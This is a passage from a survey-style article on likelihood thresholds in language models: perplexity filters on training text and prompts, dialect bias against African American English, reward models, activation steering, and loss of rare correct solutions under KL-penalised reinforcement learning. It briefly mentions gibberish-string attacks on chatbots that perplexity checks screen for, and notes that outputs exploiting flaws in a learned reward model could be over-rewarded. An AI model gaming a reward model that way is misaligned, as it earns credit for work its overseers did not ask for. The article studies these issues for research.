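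Some developers check users' prompts in the same way, because certain attacks on chatbots use strings of gibberish. *Broken-Token* (2025) describes one check that scores the whole prompt and another that scores it in chunks. How often these checks reject ordinary requests depends on the threshold and on who is writing. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) set its threshold just high enough to accept every original prompt in its tests, so it rejected none of them by design. A threshold set this way from 500 ordinary prompts would have about a 0.2% chance of rejecting a new prompt of the same kind. The risk could be much higher for a prompt written in dialect or with many spelling mistakes.

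### What filtering gains

Filtering improves models, at least when computing power is limited. Wenzek and colleagues trained simple word representations on each of their three bands and tested them on analogies. In English, accuracy was 77.9% for the head, 74.2% for the middle and 62.0% for the tail. In Polish, accuracy fell less from head to tail, from 65.3% to 59.9%.

Strict filtering can be worthwhile even when text is scarce. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) found that German models learned more from several passes through a small, carefully filtered collection than from one pass through a larger, less filtered one. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) accepts that its Arabic filters may discard some useful text, because they remove far more noise. The 2023 survey *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* reports that selecting text by perplexity worked better than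 more complicated methods, but that aggressive filtering can lower performance on many tasks.

The strongest challenge to filtering is *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* by Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026). They made five filtered versions of 670 million tokens of unfiltered Common Crawl, the strictest of which kept 2.1% of the text. Small models did better with filtering, but with enough training, models with at least 330 million parameters did better on the unfiltered text than on any of the five versions. Large models even benefited from extra pages whose words were in random order.

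Mohri and colleagues measured success by how well the models predicted three collections of cleaned, educational or synthetic text. The models trained on unfiltered data therefore did better on the kind of text that filters are meant to favour. The researchers did not test dialects.

This is consistent with the German result. A model with one billion parameters needed about ten passes through a 10-billion-token sample before the unfiltered text gave better results than a standard filtered version, so a comparison based on a single pass would have favoured filtering. For a full crawl of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues project that unfiltered text would give better results only with about 2,000 times the computing power of the largest training run they cite. Until training reaches that scale, developers have good reason to filter, but they still need ways to lose less valid text when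 they do.

### Losing less valid text

One option is to build a filter for each language or variety. *MoganBert-TR* (2026), which presents a Turkish model, reports that its first classifier also threw out legitimate short texts. A better classifier was then trained on about 6,000 documents scored by a language model. *FineWeb2* (2025) adapts its filters automatically across 1,868 combinations of language and script. For many small languages, though, almost all the text it found comes from the Bible or Wikipedia, and changing the filter cannot add writing that the crawl missed.

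Developers can also collect the missing text directly. *DiaLLM* (2026) further trained existing models on 18 varieties of English, including those of India, Nigeria and Singapore. The collection has about 20 million tokens, compared with nearly six trillion in the main training mix for Olmo 3.

The survey *Examining User-Friendly and Open-Sourced Large GPT Models* (2023) describes how some developers soften the cutoff by choosing pages at random, with better odds for higher scores, so that a few low-scoring pages still get in. A quota goes further by keeping the highest-scoring pages of each language variety. Suppose a crawl has 1,000 pages in African American English (AAE), and a filter keeps the top tenth of all pages. If only 2% of the AAE pages score that highly, 20 survive. Taking the top tenth within each variety would keep 100.

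However, a quota depends on recognising the dialect, and the classifier that Deas and colleagues used was wrong about most of the pages it labelled with the highest confidence. A quota based on it would fill up with rappers' names and search terms. Developers would need to have native speakers check the selection or use sources whose dialect they already know.

Audits can show whether any of these methods work. Dodge and colleagues recommend documenting what a filter excludes, and they advise against blocklists altogether. They published C4 with and without its blocklist, which later allowed Deas and colleagues to compare the two versions. A sample of rejected pages is mostly junk, so it is more informative to run the filter on a collection of good writing in a dialect and measure how much it removes.

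## African American English scored by language models

Filters leave little African American English (AAE) in training text, so language models are trained on few examples of its grammar. That grammar follows consistent rules. Habitual "be", for instance, marks something that happens regularly. "He be working" means he usually works, while "He working" means he is working now, so "He be working right now" sounds wrong to AAE speakers. Negative concord marks a single negation in more than one place, as in Spanish, so "She ain't never home" means she is never home.

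People who know only Standard American English (SAE) may take these forms for carelessness, and language models can describe them that way too. Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* that a model may accept "He be working" as valid but miss the difference in meaning by explaining it as a "relaxed" version of standard English.

### Six models and 17,479 tweets

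*LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, published in July 2026, tested how six open models with 14 to 70 billion parameters score real AAE. The researchers took tweets from an existing AAE collection and had Gemini 3 Flash translate each one into SAE and then back into AAE, which produced 17,479 sets of three texts. Three native AAE speakers checked 2,000 of the sets. In 91.3% of these, all three agreed on whether the SAE version kept the meaning.

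The researchers then split each tweet and its SAE translation into a context and a continuation. In one example, the AAE context is "I was finna call you later", and the continuation is "but I hadda finish my homework first". The SAE continuation has "had to" instead of "hadda". Each model scored both continuations after both contexts.

All six models assigned a higher probability to the SAE continuation after both SAE and AAE contexts, whereas a model that adapted to the writer would have favored the AAE continuation after an AAE context.

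The researchers also gave each model a context with both continuations, in random order, and asked which one followed best. Gemma-3 chose the AAE continuation after 63.4% of AAE contexts, although its probabilities favoured SAE. A model can apparently select a fitting AAE continuation when asked and still give it a low probability.

The table gives the perplexity of each continuation after a context in the same dialect, measured on 2,000 held-out tweets. The last two columns show how often each model chose AAE after an AAE context.

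| Model | AAE perplexity | SAE perplexity | Ratio | Chose AAE, first audit | Chose AAE, set-aside tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B distilled version) | 142.8 | 28.1 | 5.1 | 50.5% | 43.8% |
| Phi-4 | 123.9 | 26.7 | 4.6 | 40.1% | 39.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 67.7 | 15.5 | 4.4 | 44.6% | 41.3% |
| Phi-3 | 85.8 | 20.6 | 4.2 | 30.4% | 32.6% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 82.8 | 23.3 | 3.6 | 43.4% | 29.5% |
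| Gemma-3 | 133.4 | 56.3 | 2.4 | 63.4% | 42.9% |

Gemma-3's preference for AAE did not replicate on the held-out tweets. The multiple-choice results also depend heavily on where the researchers cut the sentences. With a different cut, Phi-4 chose AAE 60.1% of the time instead of 40.1%. The researchers attribute this to missing or repeated words where the wrong continuation joins the context, which make a model less likely to choose that continuation, regardless of dialect. They therefore rely mainly on log-probabilities, which hardly changed with the cut.

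The log-probability score adds up a model's preference for the SAE continuation across the two contexts. In every model, the score was highest for tweets with AAE constructions such as negative concord. The preference for SAE was smaller, but still present, for tweets with markers such as habitual "be".

### What the gap means for a fixed threshold

Phi-4's perplexity is 123.9 on AAE and 26.7 on SAE, a ratio of about 4.6. Each AAE token is therefore about 4.6 times less probable on average than each SAE token, even though both continuations follow a context in their own dialect. Over ten tokens, the ratio compounds to 4.6^10, so a ten-token reply in AAE is several million times less probable than one in SAE.

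The log-probability score also favors SAE, and interpreting it doesn't require assuming a length. Phi-4's average is 60.6 for the two contexts together, or about 30 for each. If the logarithms are natural, a typical SAE continuation is around ten trillion times as probable as the AAE one. A system that generated both and returned the more probable one would almost never return the AAE continuation.

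Dividing by length, as perplexity does, makes the numbers less extreme but does not remove the problem. If a filter used a perplexity cutoff of 30, like the one for legal training text in the previous section, the average SAE continuation would pass with five of the six models, while the average AAE continuation would fail with all six.

With Phi-4, the cutoff would have to rise above 124 to admit the average AAE continuation. SAE text could then pass even if it were more than four times as surprising per token as usual, so the filter would admit a lot of low-quality SAE text. A single threshold is therefore much stricter for AAE than for SAE. Separate thresholds would be fairer but, like quotas for training text, they depend on recognising the dialect.

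### Spelling, translation and word pieces

Dialect accounts for only part of the 4.6 figure, because the tweets also contain unusual spellings that the translator tidied up. In one of the paper's examples of a model "correcting" AAE, a phone "Would Hang Upp" after "less Then 1 Minute". These are informal spellings rather than features of AAE grammar, and a model would also assign low probability to a tweet by an SAE speaker that contained them.

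The translation probably also widens the gap. People wrote the AAE tweets, while a language model wrote the SAE versions, and machine text tends to be more predictable to other models than human text is. Scoring the back-translated AAE, which the same model wrote, would help separate this effect from that of dialect.

The gap is smaller in a comparison that uses more standard spelling. *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) used nine base models of 1 to 12 billion parameters to score SAE reasoning problems and versions of them rewritten by AAE speakers. The average log-probability per token was about 0.56 lower for AAE, which makes each token about 1.75 times less probable. Over ten tokens, the difference is a factor of about 270, rather than several million. Even this may be too high, because the SAE problems come from well-known tests that the models could have seen in training.

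Tokenization also contributes. A tokenizer may keep "building" as one token but split "buildin'" into three. AAE tweets had about 0.07 more tokens per word than their SAE versions across the tokenizers Yang tested.

To test the effect of token splits, Yang gave nine instruction-tuned models the problems one character at a time. The models' uncertainty about the next token was still higher in AAE than in SAE for 93% of the pairs, the same share as with ordinary tokens. The accuracy gap widened for five models and narrowed for four. The splits therefore cannot explain most of the difference, although these models were trained on ordinary tokens and might behave differently if trained on characters.

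Yang also compared how training on each text would change a model's parameters. Two texts score 1 if they push the parameters in exactly the same direction. The SAE and AAE versions of the same problem scored 0.35, while two unrelated SAE problems scored 0.57. Deleting 15% of the characters from an SAE problem gave a score of 0.36. By this measure, rewriting a problem in AAE has about the same effect as damaging its text, and many likelihood thresholds are meant to remove damaged text.

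### Truncation by dialect

No published study seems to have measured how many AAE tokens a truncation rule such as nucleus sampling excludes. Garcés Arias and colleagues did not break their exclusion rates down by dialect. The link between AAE's high perplexity and truncation is therefore an inference.

A rule with a fixed probability floor can exclude a word in African American English (AAE) while keeping its Standard American English (SAE) counterpart. For example, if the SAE word has a probability of 0.002 and the AAE word is 4.6 times less probable, the AAE word has a probability of about 0.0004. A floor of 0.0009 would then exclude only the AAE word.

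The effect on nucleus sampling is harder to predict. Nucleus sampling keeps more tokens when a model is more uncertain, as Yang found for AAE, and this could make up for some of the loss. It is unknown whether AAE speakers would use the extra tokens. Researchers could find out by running the exclusion test on the AAE tweets, since the test needs only human text and an open model.

Evidence on other varieties is just as indirect. In Yang's tests, Appalachian and Chicano English needed more tokens than SAE, while Indian and Singaporean English needed fewer. A rule-based program generated the texts in all four varieties from SAE, so real speakers' writing might give different results.

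### Reward models

Preference training can make AAE even less probable if the reward model, which scores possible replies, favours SAE. A reward model is trained to predict what people prefer, so it is not itself a likelihood gate, but developers usually build one from a pretrained language model.

Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse reply. They used a rule-based method to translate the prompts and replies into African American English, then checked whether the models still gave the better reply a higher score. Accuracy fell for all 17 models, by four percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12.

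In one case, the prompt asked for a partner's iPhone PIN. The reward model scored a refusal higher than a reply containing "1234" when the prompt was in Standard American English, but it scored the "1234" reply higher when the prompt was in African American English (AAE). The AAE prompt differed only in omitting "is" and the possessive ending, as AAE grammar allows.

Mire and colleagues also found that all 17 reward models scored SAE replies to AAE prompts higher than the same replies in AAE. Training a chatbot with such a reward model would teach it to answer AAE prompts in SAE.

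The reward models' scores may partly reflect poor translations. AAE speakers had rated the naturalness of text from one of the translation tools at only 3 out of 5. When Mire and colleagues scored human-written AAE and SAE texts without prompts, six reward models gave SAE significantly higher scores, nine favored AAE, and two showed no significant difference. But most of these texts were tweets, which are very different from chatbot replies.

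Yang's results are also evidence against a uniform penalty. On average, the ten reward models tested scored SAE higher in problems about algorithms and AAE higher in problems about logic and planning, but all the differences were small. Only the dialect of the question changed, not that of the answer, so the experiment did not test whether reward models accept replies written in AAE. The lower accuracy that Mire and colleagues found is better supported than the claim that reward models score AAE lower in general, though it also depends on machine-translated text.

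### Judgements about speakers

Dialect can also affect how a model describes people. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave models tweets in AAE or SAE and measured the probability of different words describing the writer. Negative words such as "lazy" were more probable after AAE, although the prompts did not mention race. Larger models and training on human feedback did not solve the problem.

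Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, found similar bias in three newer models. They used 2,019 pairs of tweets with the same intent and asked the models for ratings of traits such as intelligence and rudeness. The gap in ratings between dialects was larger when a model saw both tweets together, as it might when ranking job applicants. Fine-tuning a model to rate both versions the same reduced the gap for some traits when it rated tweets separately, but less consistently when it compared them directly. The paper also describes a study by Bui and colleagues in which models associated some German dialects with more negative traits than standard German.

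The July 2026 audit found that dialect changes simpler judgements too. The researchers asked each model whether tweets were positive, negative or neutral, and looked at those that kept their label when translated into SAE and back into AAE. Depending on the model, 13 to 48% of these tweets got a different label in their SAE version.

### Steering a model towards the writer's dialect

The researchers behind the audit tried to correct the preference for SAE by changing a model's internal state while it runs, without retraining it. This technique is called activation steering. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers for every token. The method works as follows:

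1. Run the model on 7,000 pairs of AAE and SAE contexts and record each layer's numbers at the last token.
2. Subtract the SAE numbers from the AAE numbers and average the differences. This gives each layer a "dialect direction" that points from SAE towards AAE.
3. Find the layers that matter most. On 1,200 other tweets, add noise to the AAE words at the input, restore one layer at a time to its original state, and measure how far this moves the model back towards the AAE continuation. Keep the best four layers.
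4. While the model runs, add the dialect direction to those four layers at every token.

For a layer whose numbers are h, with dialect direction v, the new numbers are:

h′ = h + β × w × v

The weight w is larger for layers that had more effect in step 3, and β sets the overall strength. The researchers chose β for each model using another 1,000 pairs, then tested the method on the 2,000 tweets they had set aside.

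Steering raised the share of AAE choices after AAE contexts by 18 to 24 percentage points, to between 50 and 66%. Fine-tuning on continuations that matched the dialect of their context raised it by 6 to 12 points, and adding four worked examples to the prompt raised it by 5 to 10. The models chose SAE after SAE contexts about as often as before, and their scores on general knowledge and mathematics changed by no more than 2.5 points.

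Three native AAE speakers then compared steered and ordinary continuations of 200 AAE contexts without knowing which was which. They judged the steered version a better match for the writer's dialect 73% of the time and the ordinary version 10% of the time. They found the ordinary version exaggerated in 35% of cases and the steered version in 5%. However, the raters belonged to the research team, and all the contexts were tweets with at least one clear AAE feature.

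The effect on probability was much smaller. Phi-4's perplexity fell from 123.9 to 107.4 on AAE and rose from 26.7 to 27.9 on SAE. AAE tokens went from about 4.6 times less probable than SAE tokens to about 3.8 times, so a ten-token AAE reply would still be hundreds of thousands of times less probable than an SAE reply of the same length. A fixed threshold would reject nearly as much AAE as before.

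At the highest strength tested, steering raised Phi-4's perplexity on SAE by 70% and also raised its perplexity on AAE. Even at the chosen setting, it raised Phi-3's perplexity on SAE by 19%. The method requires access to a model's internal states, so people who use a closed model through a company's service cannot apply it themselves. Someone could also reverse the steering direction to suppress AAE.

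### Accepting a dialect and imitating it

Many AAE speakers may not want a chatbot to write in AAE. In *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025) asked 104 Black Americans how a system should write in seven situations, including customer service, email and text messages. Most wanted either mainstream English or a setting that let them choose. They favoured mainstream English for email and were more open to a system that automatically matched their dialect for text messages. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAE speakers rated a chatbot that used AAE as less trustworthy than one that used SAE.

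*Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that models' attempts at AAE are often ungrammatical and reinforce stereotypes. Sandoval and colleagues got better results by including real examples of AAE in the prompt. A separate group of 228 Black Americans rated the output on a scale from −2 to 2. When GPT-4o mini continued interviews with AAE speakers, raters agreed more strongly that its text sounded like something a Black American would say (1.01) than that the speakers' real words did (0.39).

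The model may have been overusing features of African American English (AAE). Its continuations scored 1.18 for the presence of these features, compared with 0.18 for the real interviews. Raters also found Llama 3's continuations of tweets slightly mocking on average, at 0.14, compared with −0.79 for the original tweets.

These are good reasons for a chatbot not to use AAE unasked, but they do not justify treating people's AAE messages worse. Someone who wants replies in SAE still needs the system to accept a message in AAE, judge it fairly and answer it as accurately as the same message in SAE. A filter that rejects the message for its high perplexity does not meet that need.

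When a system completes a user's own sentence, it writes in the user's name, and a continuation in SAE can change how that person sounds. The survey suggests leaving the choice of dialect to the user, with mainstream English as the default in formal settings. A developer could keep β at zero until the user turns steering on, but would have to check that the sampling cutoff does not remove the AAE words the user has asked for.

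## Rare correct solutions in reinforcement learning with a reference model

Most of the difficulties with dialect don't arise in mathematics, programming and formal proof, because a program can check whether an answer is right. But developers often train models with a penalty for moving away from a reference model, partly to keep the text coherent and partly as a safety measure. This penalty affects which correct solutions the trained model still produces, so rare ones may be lost.

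The usual method for such tasks is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a verifier gives each correct attempt a reward of 1 and each wrong one 0. A common version, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples a group of attempts at each problem. It scores each attempt by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If 4 of 32 attempts are correct, each correct one scores about +2.6 and each wrong one about −0.4. If all 32 are correct, or all are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

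### The best possible result of penalised training

With a KL penalty, training tries to maximise

J = Σ π(y) R(y) − β × Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

Here π(y) and π_ref(y) are the probabilities of output y under the trained model and the reference model, and R(y) is its reward. The second sum is the KL divergence between the two models, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible π follows in three steps:

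1. Combine the two sums: J = −β × Σ π(y) log[π(y) / (π_ref(y) × e^(R(y)/β))].
2. Let Z be the total of π_ref(y) × e^(R(y)/β) over all outputs. Dividing by Z gives a proper probability distribution, G(y) = π_ref(y) × e^(R(y)/β) / Z.
3. Then J = β log Z − β × KL(π‖G). The first term does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so J is highest when π = G.

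In words, the new probability is proportional to the reference probability times e^(reward/β).

Suppose a problem has two correct solutions. The reference model gives one a probability of 0.5 and the other 0.001, and wrong answers share the remaining 0.499. The table shows the best possible result for several values of β.

| β | Common solution | Rare solution | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50% | 0.10% | 49.9% |
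| 1 | 73.0% | 0.15% | 26.8% |
| 0.5 | 87.9% | 0.18% | 11.9% |
| 0.1 | 99.8% | 0.20% | 0.005% |

Weakening the penalty for diverging from the reference model removes the wrong answers, but the common correct solution stays 500 times as probable as the rare one. Both earn the same reward, so training multiplies their probabilities by the same factor.

To become as probable as the common solution, the rare one must earn a reward that is higher by β × ln(500), or about 6.2β. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, describe 0.001 as a commonly used β, which makes the required difference about 0.006. At that β, a difference of 0.02 would make the rare solution nearly a million times as probable as the common one. With a weak penalty, one solution therefore gets almost all the probability unless the difference in rewards falls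 within a narrow range.

GX-Chen and colleagues simulated a choice between a likely output with a reward of 0.75 and a less likely one with a reward of 1. They calculated that the model should switch to preferring the less likely output when β fell below about 0.13, and the switch occurred between 0.15 and 0.10. They conclude that a narrow range of outputs is often the correct solution to the problem that developers set, so better optimisation would not widen the range.

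*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to argue that the penalty prevents mode collapse, since every output the reference model can produce keeps a nonzero probability. The two results are compatible. A solution with a probability of 0.2% will almost never appear in a single reply, but it has an 86% chance of appearing at least once in 1,000 attempts, which is useful to someone with a verifier.

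### Forward and reverse KL

Many researchers blame the loss of variety on the kind of KL divergence used. The divergence between a model π and a target p depends on their order. Reverse KL, KL(π‖p), averages over the model's outputs, and forward KL, KL(p‖π), averages over the target's.

Suppose the target assigns probability 0.5 to each of two good answers, and the model assigns them 0.999 and 0.001. Reverse KL is then 0.69 and forward KL is 2.76. If the model gives the second answer zero probability, reverse KL barely changes, while forward KL becomes infinite. Textbooks therefore describe reverse KL as mode-seeking and forward KL as mass-covering.

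*Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes collapse to reverse KL and trains with an approximation of forward KL instead. In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) also criticise the field's focus on reverse KL.

GX-Chen and colleagues object that the textbook labels describe models too simple to match their target. A single bell curve fitted to two peaks has to cover one peak or straddle both. A flexible model can match both peaks exactly, and then either divergence is zero. On this view the trouble lies in the target G itself, which keeps the 500 to 1 ratio. Penalising the forward divergence from the reference model instead changes the best result to

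new probability = β × reference probability / (Λ − reward)

where Λ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Equal rewards still mean equal multipliers, so the ratio remains 500 to 1.

The older explanation may still matter if a real model cannot reach the target, which is the case *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses. Suppose training can reach only two models. One keeps most of the variety, answers 99.0% of problems correctly and has a KL divergence of 1 from the reference. The other is narrower, answers 99.5% correctly and has a divergence of 4. When β is 0.01, J is higher for the varied model (0.980 against 0.955). When β is 0.001, it is higher for the narrower one (0.991 against 0.989). So a weak penalty lets a tiny gain in accuracy outweigh a large loss of variety. Language models are far more flexible than a bell curve but not perfectly flexible,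 and both explanations are probably partly right.

Reverse KL also has an advantage. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that it can move one group of outputs towards the target without disturbing the others, while forward KL may pull probability away from what the model had already learned.

### Higher rewards for rare correct answers

GX-Chen and colleagues fix the target by changing the reward. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), leaves the reward alone for any output below a quality threshold. For an output y at or above it, the new reward is

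R(z) + β × (log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y))

where z is the good output that the reference model finds most probable. In the earlier example, the common solution keeps its reward of 1 and the rare one gets 1 + 6.2β, exactly the lead it needs to draw level.

In the first experiment, a small Qwen model had to produce either "1" or "2" at random. With ordinary training, all but one run settled on a single answer, usually "1", which the model already favoured before training. With MARA, many runs produced the two about equally often.

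The gains were smaller in realistic tasks. On creative questions, the best version of MARA averaged 4.62 distinct kinds of answer, compared with 3.96 for GRPO and 4.01 for the untrained model, and it also scored higher on a separate reward model. On a measure of difference in meaning, it equalled GRPO, and both scored below the untrained model. In one drug discovery task, MARA raised the average number of good molecules found from 6,569 to 6,834, but the number of structurally distinct groups fell from 67 to 59.

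The method also needs a reliable reward, because the bonus grows as an output becomes less probable. This is safe with a proof checker, but an improbable output that exploits a flaw in a learned reward model would get a large bonus. With such a model, a good but unusual answer might also never reach the threshold, because raters prefer familiar text.

### Counting attempts: pass@k and majority voting

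Whether a rare solution is worth keeping depends on how many attempts a system makes and how it picks one. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and researchers average this over a set of problems.

Training can make a model more likely to solve a problem in one attempt but less likely to solve it in many, averaged across problems. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 10% of the time, and training raises the first to 90% but lowers the second to zero. Pass@1 rises from 10% to 45%, while pass@50 falls from 99.5% to 50%. Li et al. describe this pattern as frequent after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

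Pass@k assumes that a verifier can pick out the correct attempt. Without one, a system can use majority voting, which returns the most common final answer. If each attempt has a 40% chance of giving the correct answer and a 30% chance of giving the most common wrong one, a vote over 1,000 attempts is almost always right.

If the two shares are swapped, the vote is almost always wrong, although about 300 of the 1,000 attempts contain the correct answer. Voting therefore filters final answers by likelihood and keeps only the most probable one. It does not penalize unusual methods, since an unusual derivation of the most common answer counts as much as a standard one.

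### What happens without the penalty

Removing the penalty does not protect the rare solution. At β = 0, every mixture of correct solutions earns the same average reward, so the outcome depends on how training happens to proceed. Solutions that the model samples more often get more reinforcement, which makes the model sample them even more often.

In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer to find paths between points in a network of 100 points, where many pairs had several valid routes. Without a penalty, the model reached 100% accuracy on the training problems, but the number of different correct paths it found in 100 attempts kept falling. Eventually it gave only one path for each pair, and its accuracy on new pairs declined as its paths became less varied.

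Wang and colleagues also prove that this drift continues after the model stops making mistakes. Under their assumptions, each further training step leaves the model, on average, at least as far from an even spread over the valid next points as before.

The KL penalty stopped the decline. A stronger penalty preserved more variety but lowered training accuracy. Because the penalty holds the trained model close to the base model, it keeps a valid step that has low probability under the base model from disappearing, but also from becoming very likely. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how good the base model was.

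*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes the collapse to maximising average reward, and says the penalty can counteract it but needs careful tuning. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the outcome's current probability. If correct answers have a reward of 1, one with probability 0.001 would then receive 1,000 and one with probability 0.5 would receive 2. This cancels the advantage that more probable answers get from being sampled more often.

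### Solution mode collapse

Measuring variety among correct answers is harder than measuring accuracy, because two answers may differ only in wording. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) introduces ModeBench, a benchmark in which a program checks whether an answer is correct and identifies which solution it represents. The tasks include colouring a graph so that neighbouring points have different colours, and choosing ingredients that satisfy dietary limits.

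Their measure of variety is the chance that two random correct answers to a problem are different solutions:

diversity = 1 − Σ q_c²

where q_c is the share of correct answers that use solution c. An even split between two solutions gives 0.5, and the 500 to 1 split gives 0.004. The measure ignores wrong answers, so a model cannot raise it just by becoming more accurate. Solution mode collapse is a fall in this number during training.

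One study trained a Qwen model with three billion parameters using three reinforcement learning methods on five kinds of task, and diversity fell in 14 of the 15 combinations. On the programming task, the number of test problems that the model solved in more than one way fell from 73 to as few as 22.

Leading models also produce few distinct solutions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, answered 128 graph problems correctly eight times each, but gave an average of only 1.16 different colourings per problem. On programming problems, 512 attempts at each found less than 2% of the known solutions. These tests did not compare the models before and after reinforcement learning, so they cannot show what caused the lack of variety. The lack of variety also does not harm a user who needs only one valid colouring.

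d'Aliberti and colleagues then compared two ways of keeping variety in a model with half a billion parameters. One was a KL penalty. The other was replay, which stores one example of each correct solution that the model finds and keeps training on all of them equally. The table shows two tasks, with the strongest penalty tested, β = 0.3. In the equation task, the model has to choose a sequence of algebraic steps that isolates x.

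| Task | Method | Diversity | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing ingredients | KL penalty | 0.93 | 83% |
| Choosing ingredients | Replay | 0.56 | 80% |
| Solving equations | KL penalty | 0.10 | 21% |
| Solving equations | Replay | 0.04 | 82% |

A KL penalty can preserve only the variety that the reference model has, so it did better on the ingredients task, where the untrained model already gave varied answers, with a diversity of 0.91. On the equations, staying close to the untrained model kept a little more variety but ruined accuracy. In graph colouring, replay gave the better balance at every penalty strength tested.

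Replay can store only solutions that the model has found at least once, but how often the model finds them no longer matters. When the researchers instead replayed solutions in proportion to how often the model found them, the small model produced about 0.3 fewer extra solutions per problem over eight attempts, with no clear difference in accuracy.

### Rank bias in theorem proving

In the formula for the best possible result, equally correct solutions keep the ratio of probabilities they had in the reference model. In practice, the rarer solution can lose probability relative to the more common one. He, Fried and Welleck (2025), in *Rewarding the Unlikely*, used GRPO to train a model to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step. They trained it on 9,600 theorems, with 32 attempts per theorem.

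On 200 other theorems, the trained model clearly outperformed the original model with up to 16 attempts. The advantage then shrank, and at the largest numbers of attempts, up to 512, the original model solved more theorems. To see why, the researchers ranked the correct proofs of each training theorem by their probability under the original model and checked which ones had become more probable. Training had usually raised the probability of the most likely proofs but almost never that of the rarest, although both had earned the same reward.

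Andre He and colleagues call this pattern rank bias. The GRPO formula does not favour probable proofs, so they suspect the bias comes from how the optimiser updates the model. It matters most for pass@k at large k. If a theorem's only proof has a probability of 1 in 512, pass@512 is 63%, and making the proof 20% more probable raises it to 70%. If the proof has a probability of one half, pass@512 is already almost 100%, so the same increase barely changes it.

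Their remedy, the unlikeliness reward, takes something off the reward for probable proofs:

reward = R × (1 − 0.25 × (G − rank) / G)

R is 1 for a correct proof and 0 for a wrong one, G is the number of attempts, and the most probable attempt has rank 0. With 32 attempts, a correct proof earns 0.75 if it is the most probable attempt and 0.99 if it is the least probable. A wrong proof earns nothing, however improbable it is.

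This small discount can cause training to lower the probability of correct proofs. Suppose 30 of the 32 attempts are correct and the two wrong ones are the least probable. The average reward is then about 0.81, so the eight most probable proofs, which earn between 0.75 and 0.80, score below average. Training makes them less probable, which leaves more probability for the others.

The new reward raised pass@k considerably when k was large and lowered it slightly when k was one or two. During training, the best version solved 8,065 of the 9,600 theorems, compared with 7,860 for ordinary GRPO and 7,707 for the untrained model. Taking more optimisation steps on each batch also helped, because the most likely proofs soon hit GRPO's limit on how far one batch can change their probabilities, but it slowed training.

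These runs also used a stronger KL penalty, so the researchers tested that change separately. Raising the penalty's coefficient from 0.02 to 0.10 stopped pass@k from falling but did not raise it much above the original model's. As the formula predicts, the penalty kept the rare proofs from becoming less likely without making them more likely.

A larger run gave a more modest result. The new model solved 88.8% of the held-out theorems within 128 attempts, against 87.5% for DeepSeek's own reinforcement-trained prover, and the reported error ranges overlap. On the standard miniF2F test, the new model scored slightly lower, with 50.6% against 51.2%. He and colleagues add that models which reason at length before answering may behave differently.

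### Improbable words that open a new line of reasoning

Training can also suppress individual words. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) examined words such as "wait", "however" and "perhaps", which a model often uses when it starts to reconsider its approach. When an attempt fails, GRPO lowers the probability of the tokens in it, including a "wait" that was reasonable to try. Over time, the model stopped using such words where they were improbable and used them mainly where it already gave them a high probability.

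Qwen3-14B averaged 50.4% accuracy on five mathematics tests when trained with a general reward for randomness, and 57.4% without it. The reward also raised the probability of words that had no place in a mathematical argument, such as "cost" and "fine".

Huang and colleagues therefore protect only some improbable tokens. Their method, Lp-Reg, uses the min-p rule described earlier. It sets aside every token with less than 2% of the top token's probability as noise and rescales the rest into a cleaned-up distribution. It then adds a forward KL penalty that keeps the model from dropping what remains. The penalty applies only to a token that meets three conditions:

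- it is among the least probable 1% or so of the tokens in the current batch;
- it is above the noise threshold;
- it comes from an attempt that scored below average.

With Qwen3-14B, Lp-Reg reached an average of 60.2%, compared with 57.5% for the next best method. With an older 32-billion-parameter model, the lead was smaller, 52.5% to 51.5%. Each figure is the best score a method reached at any point in training, which inflates the results for all of them.

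Lp-Reg protects improbable tokens only if their probability exceeds a threshold. If the top token has a probability of 0.9, the cutoff is 0.018, so the method protects a "wait" at 0.03 but not an equally useful word at 0.01. The researchers justify the threshold by showing that, among improbable tokens, words like "wait" consistently had a higher average probability than irrelevant ones. They accept that no threshold separates the two groups perfectly.

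The threshold was nevertheless essential, because without it randomness rose sharply and accuracy collapsed. It is also milder than truncation, since the model can still produce tokens below the threshold even though they are not protected.

### Does such training only sharpen the base model?

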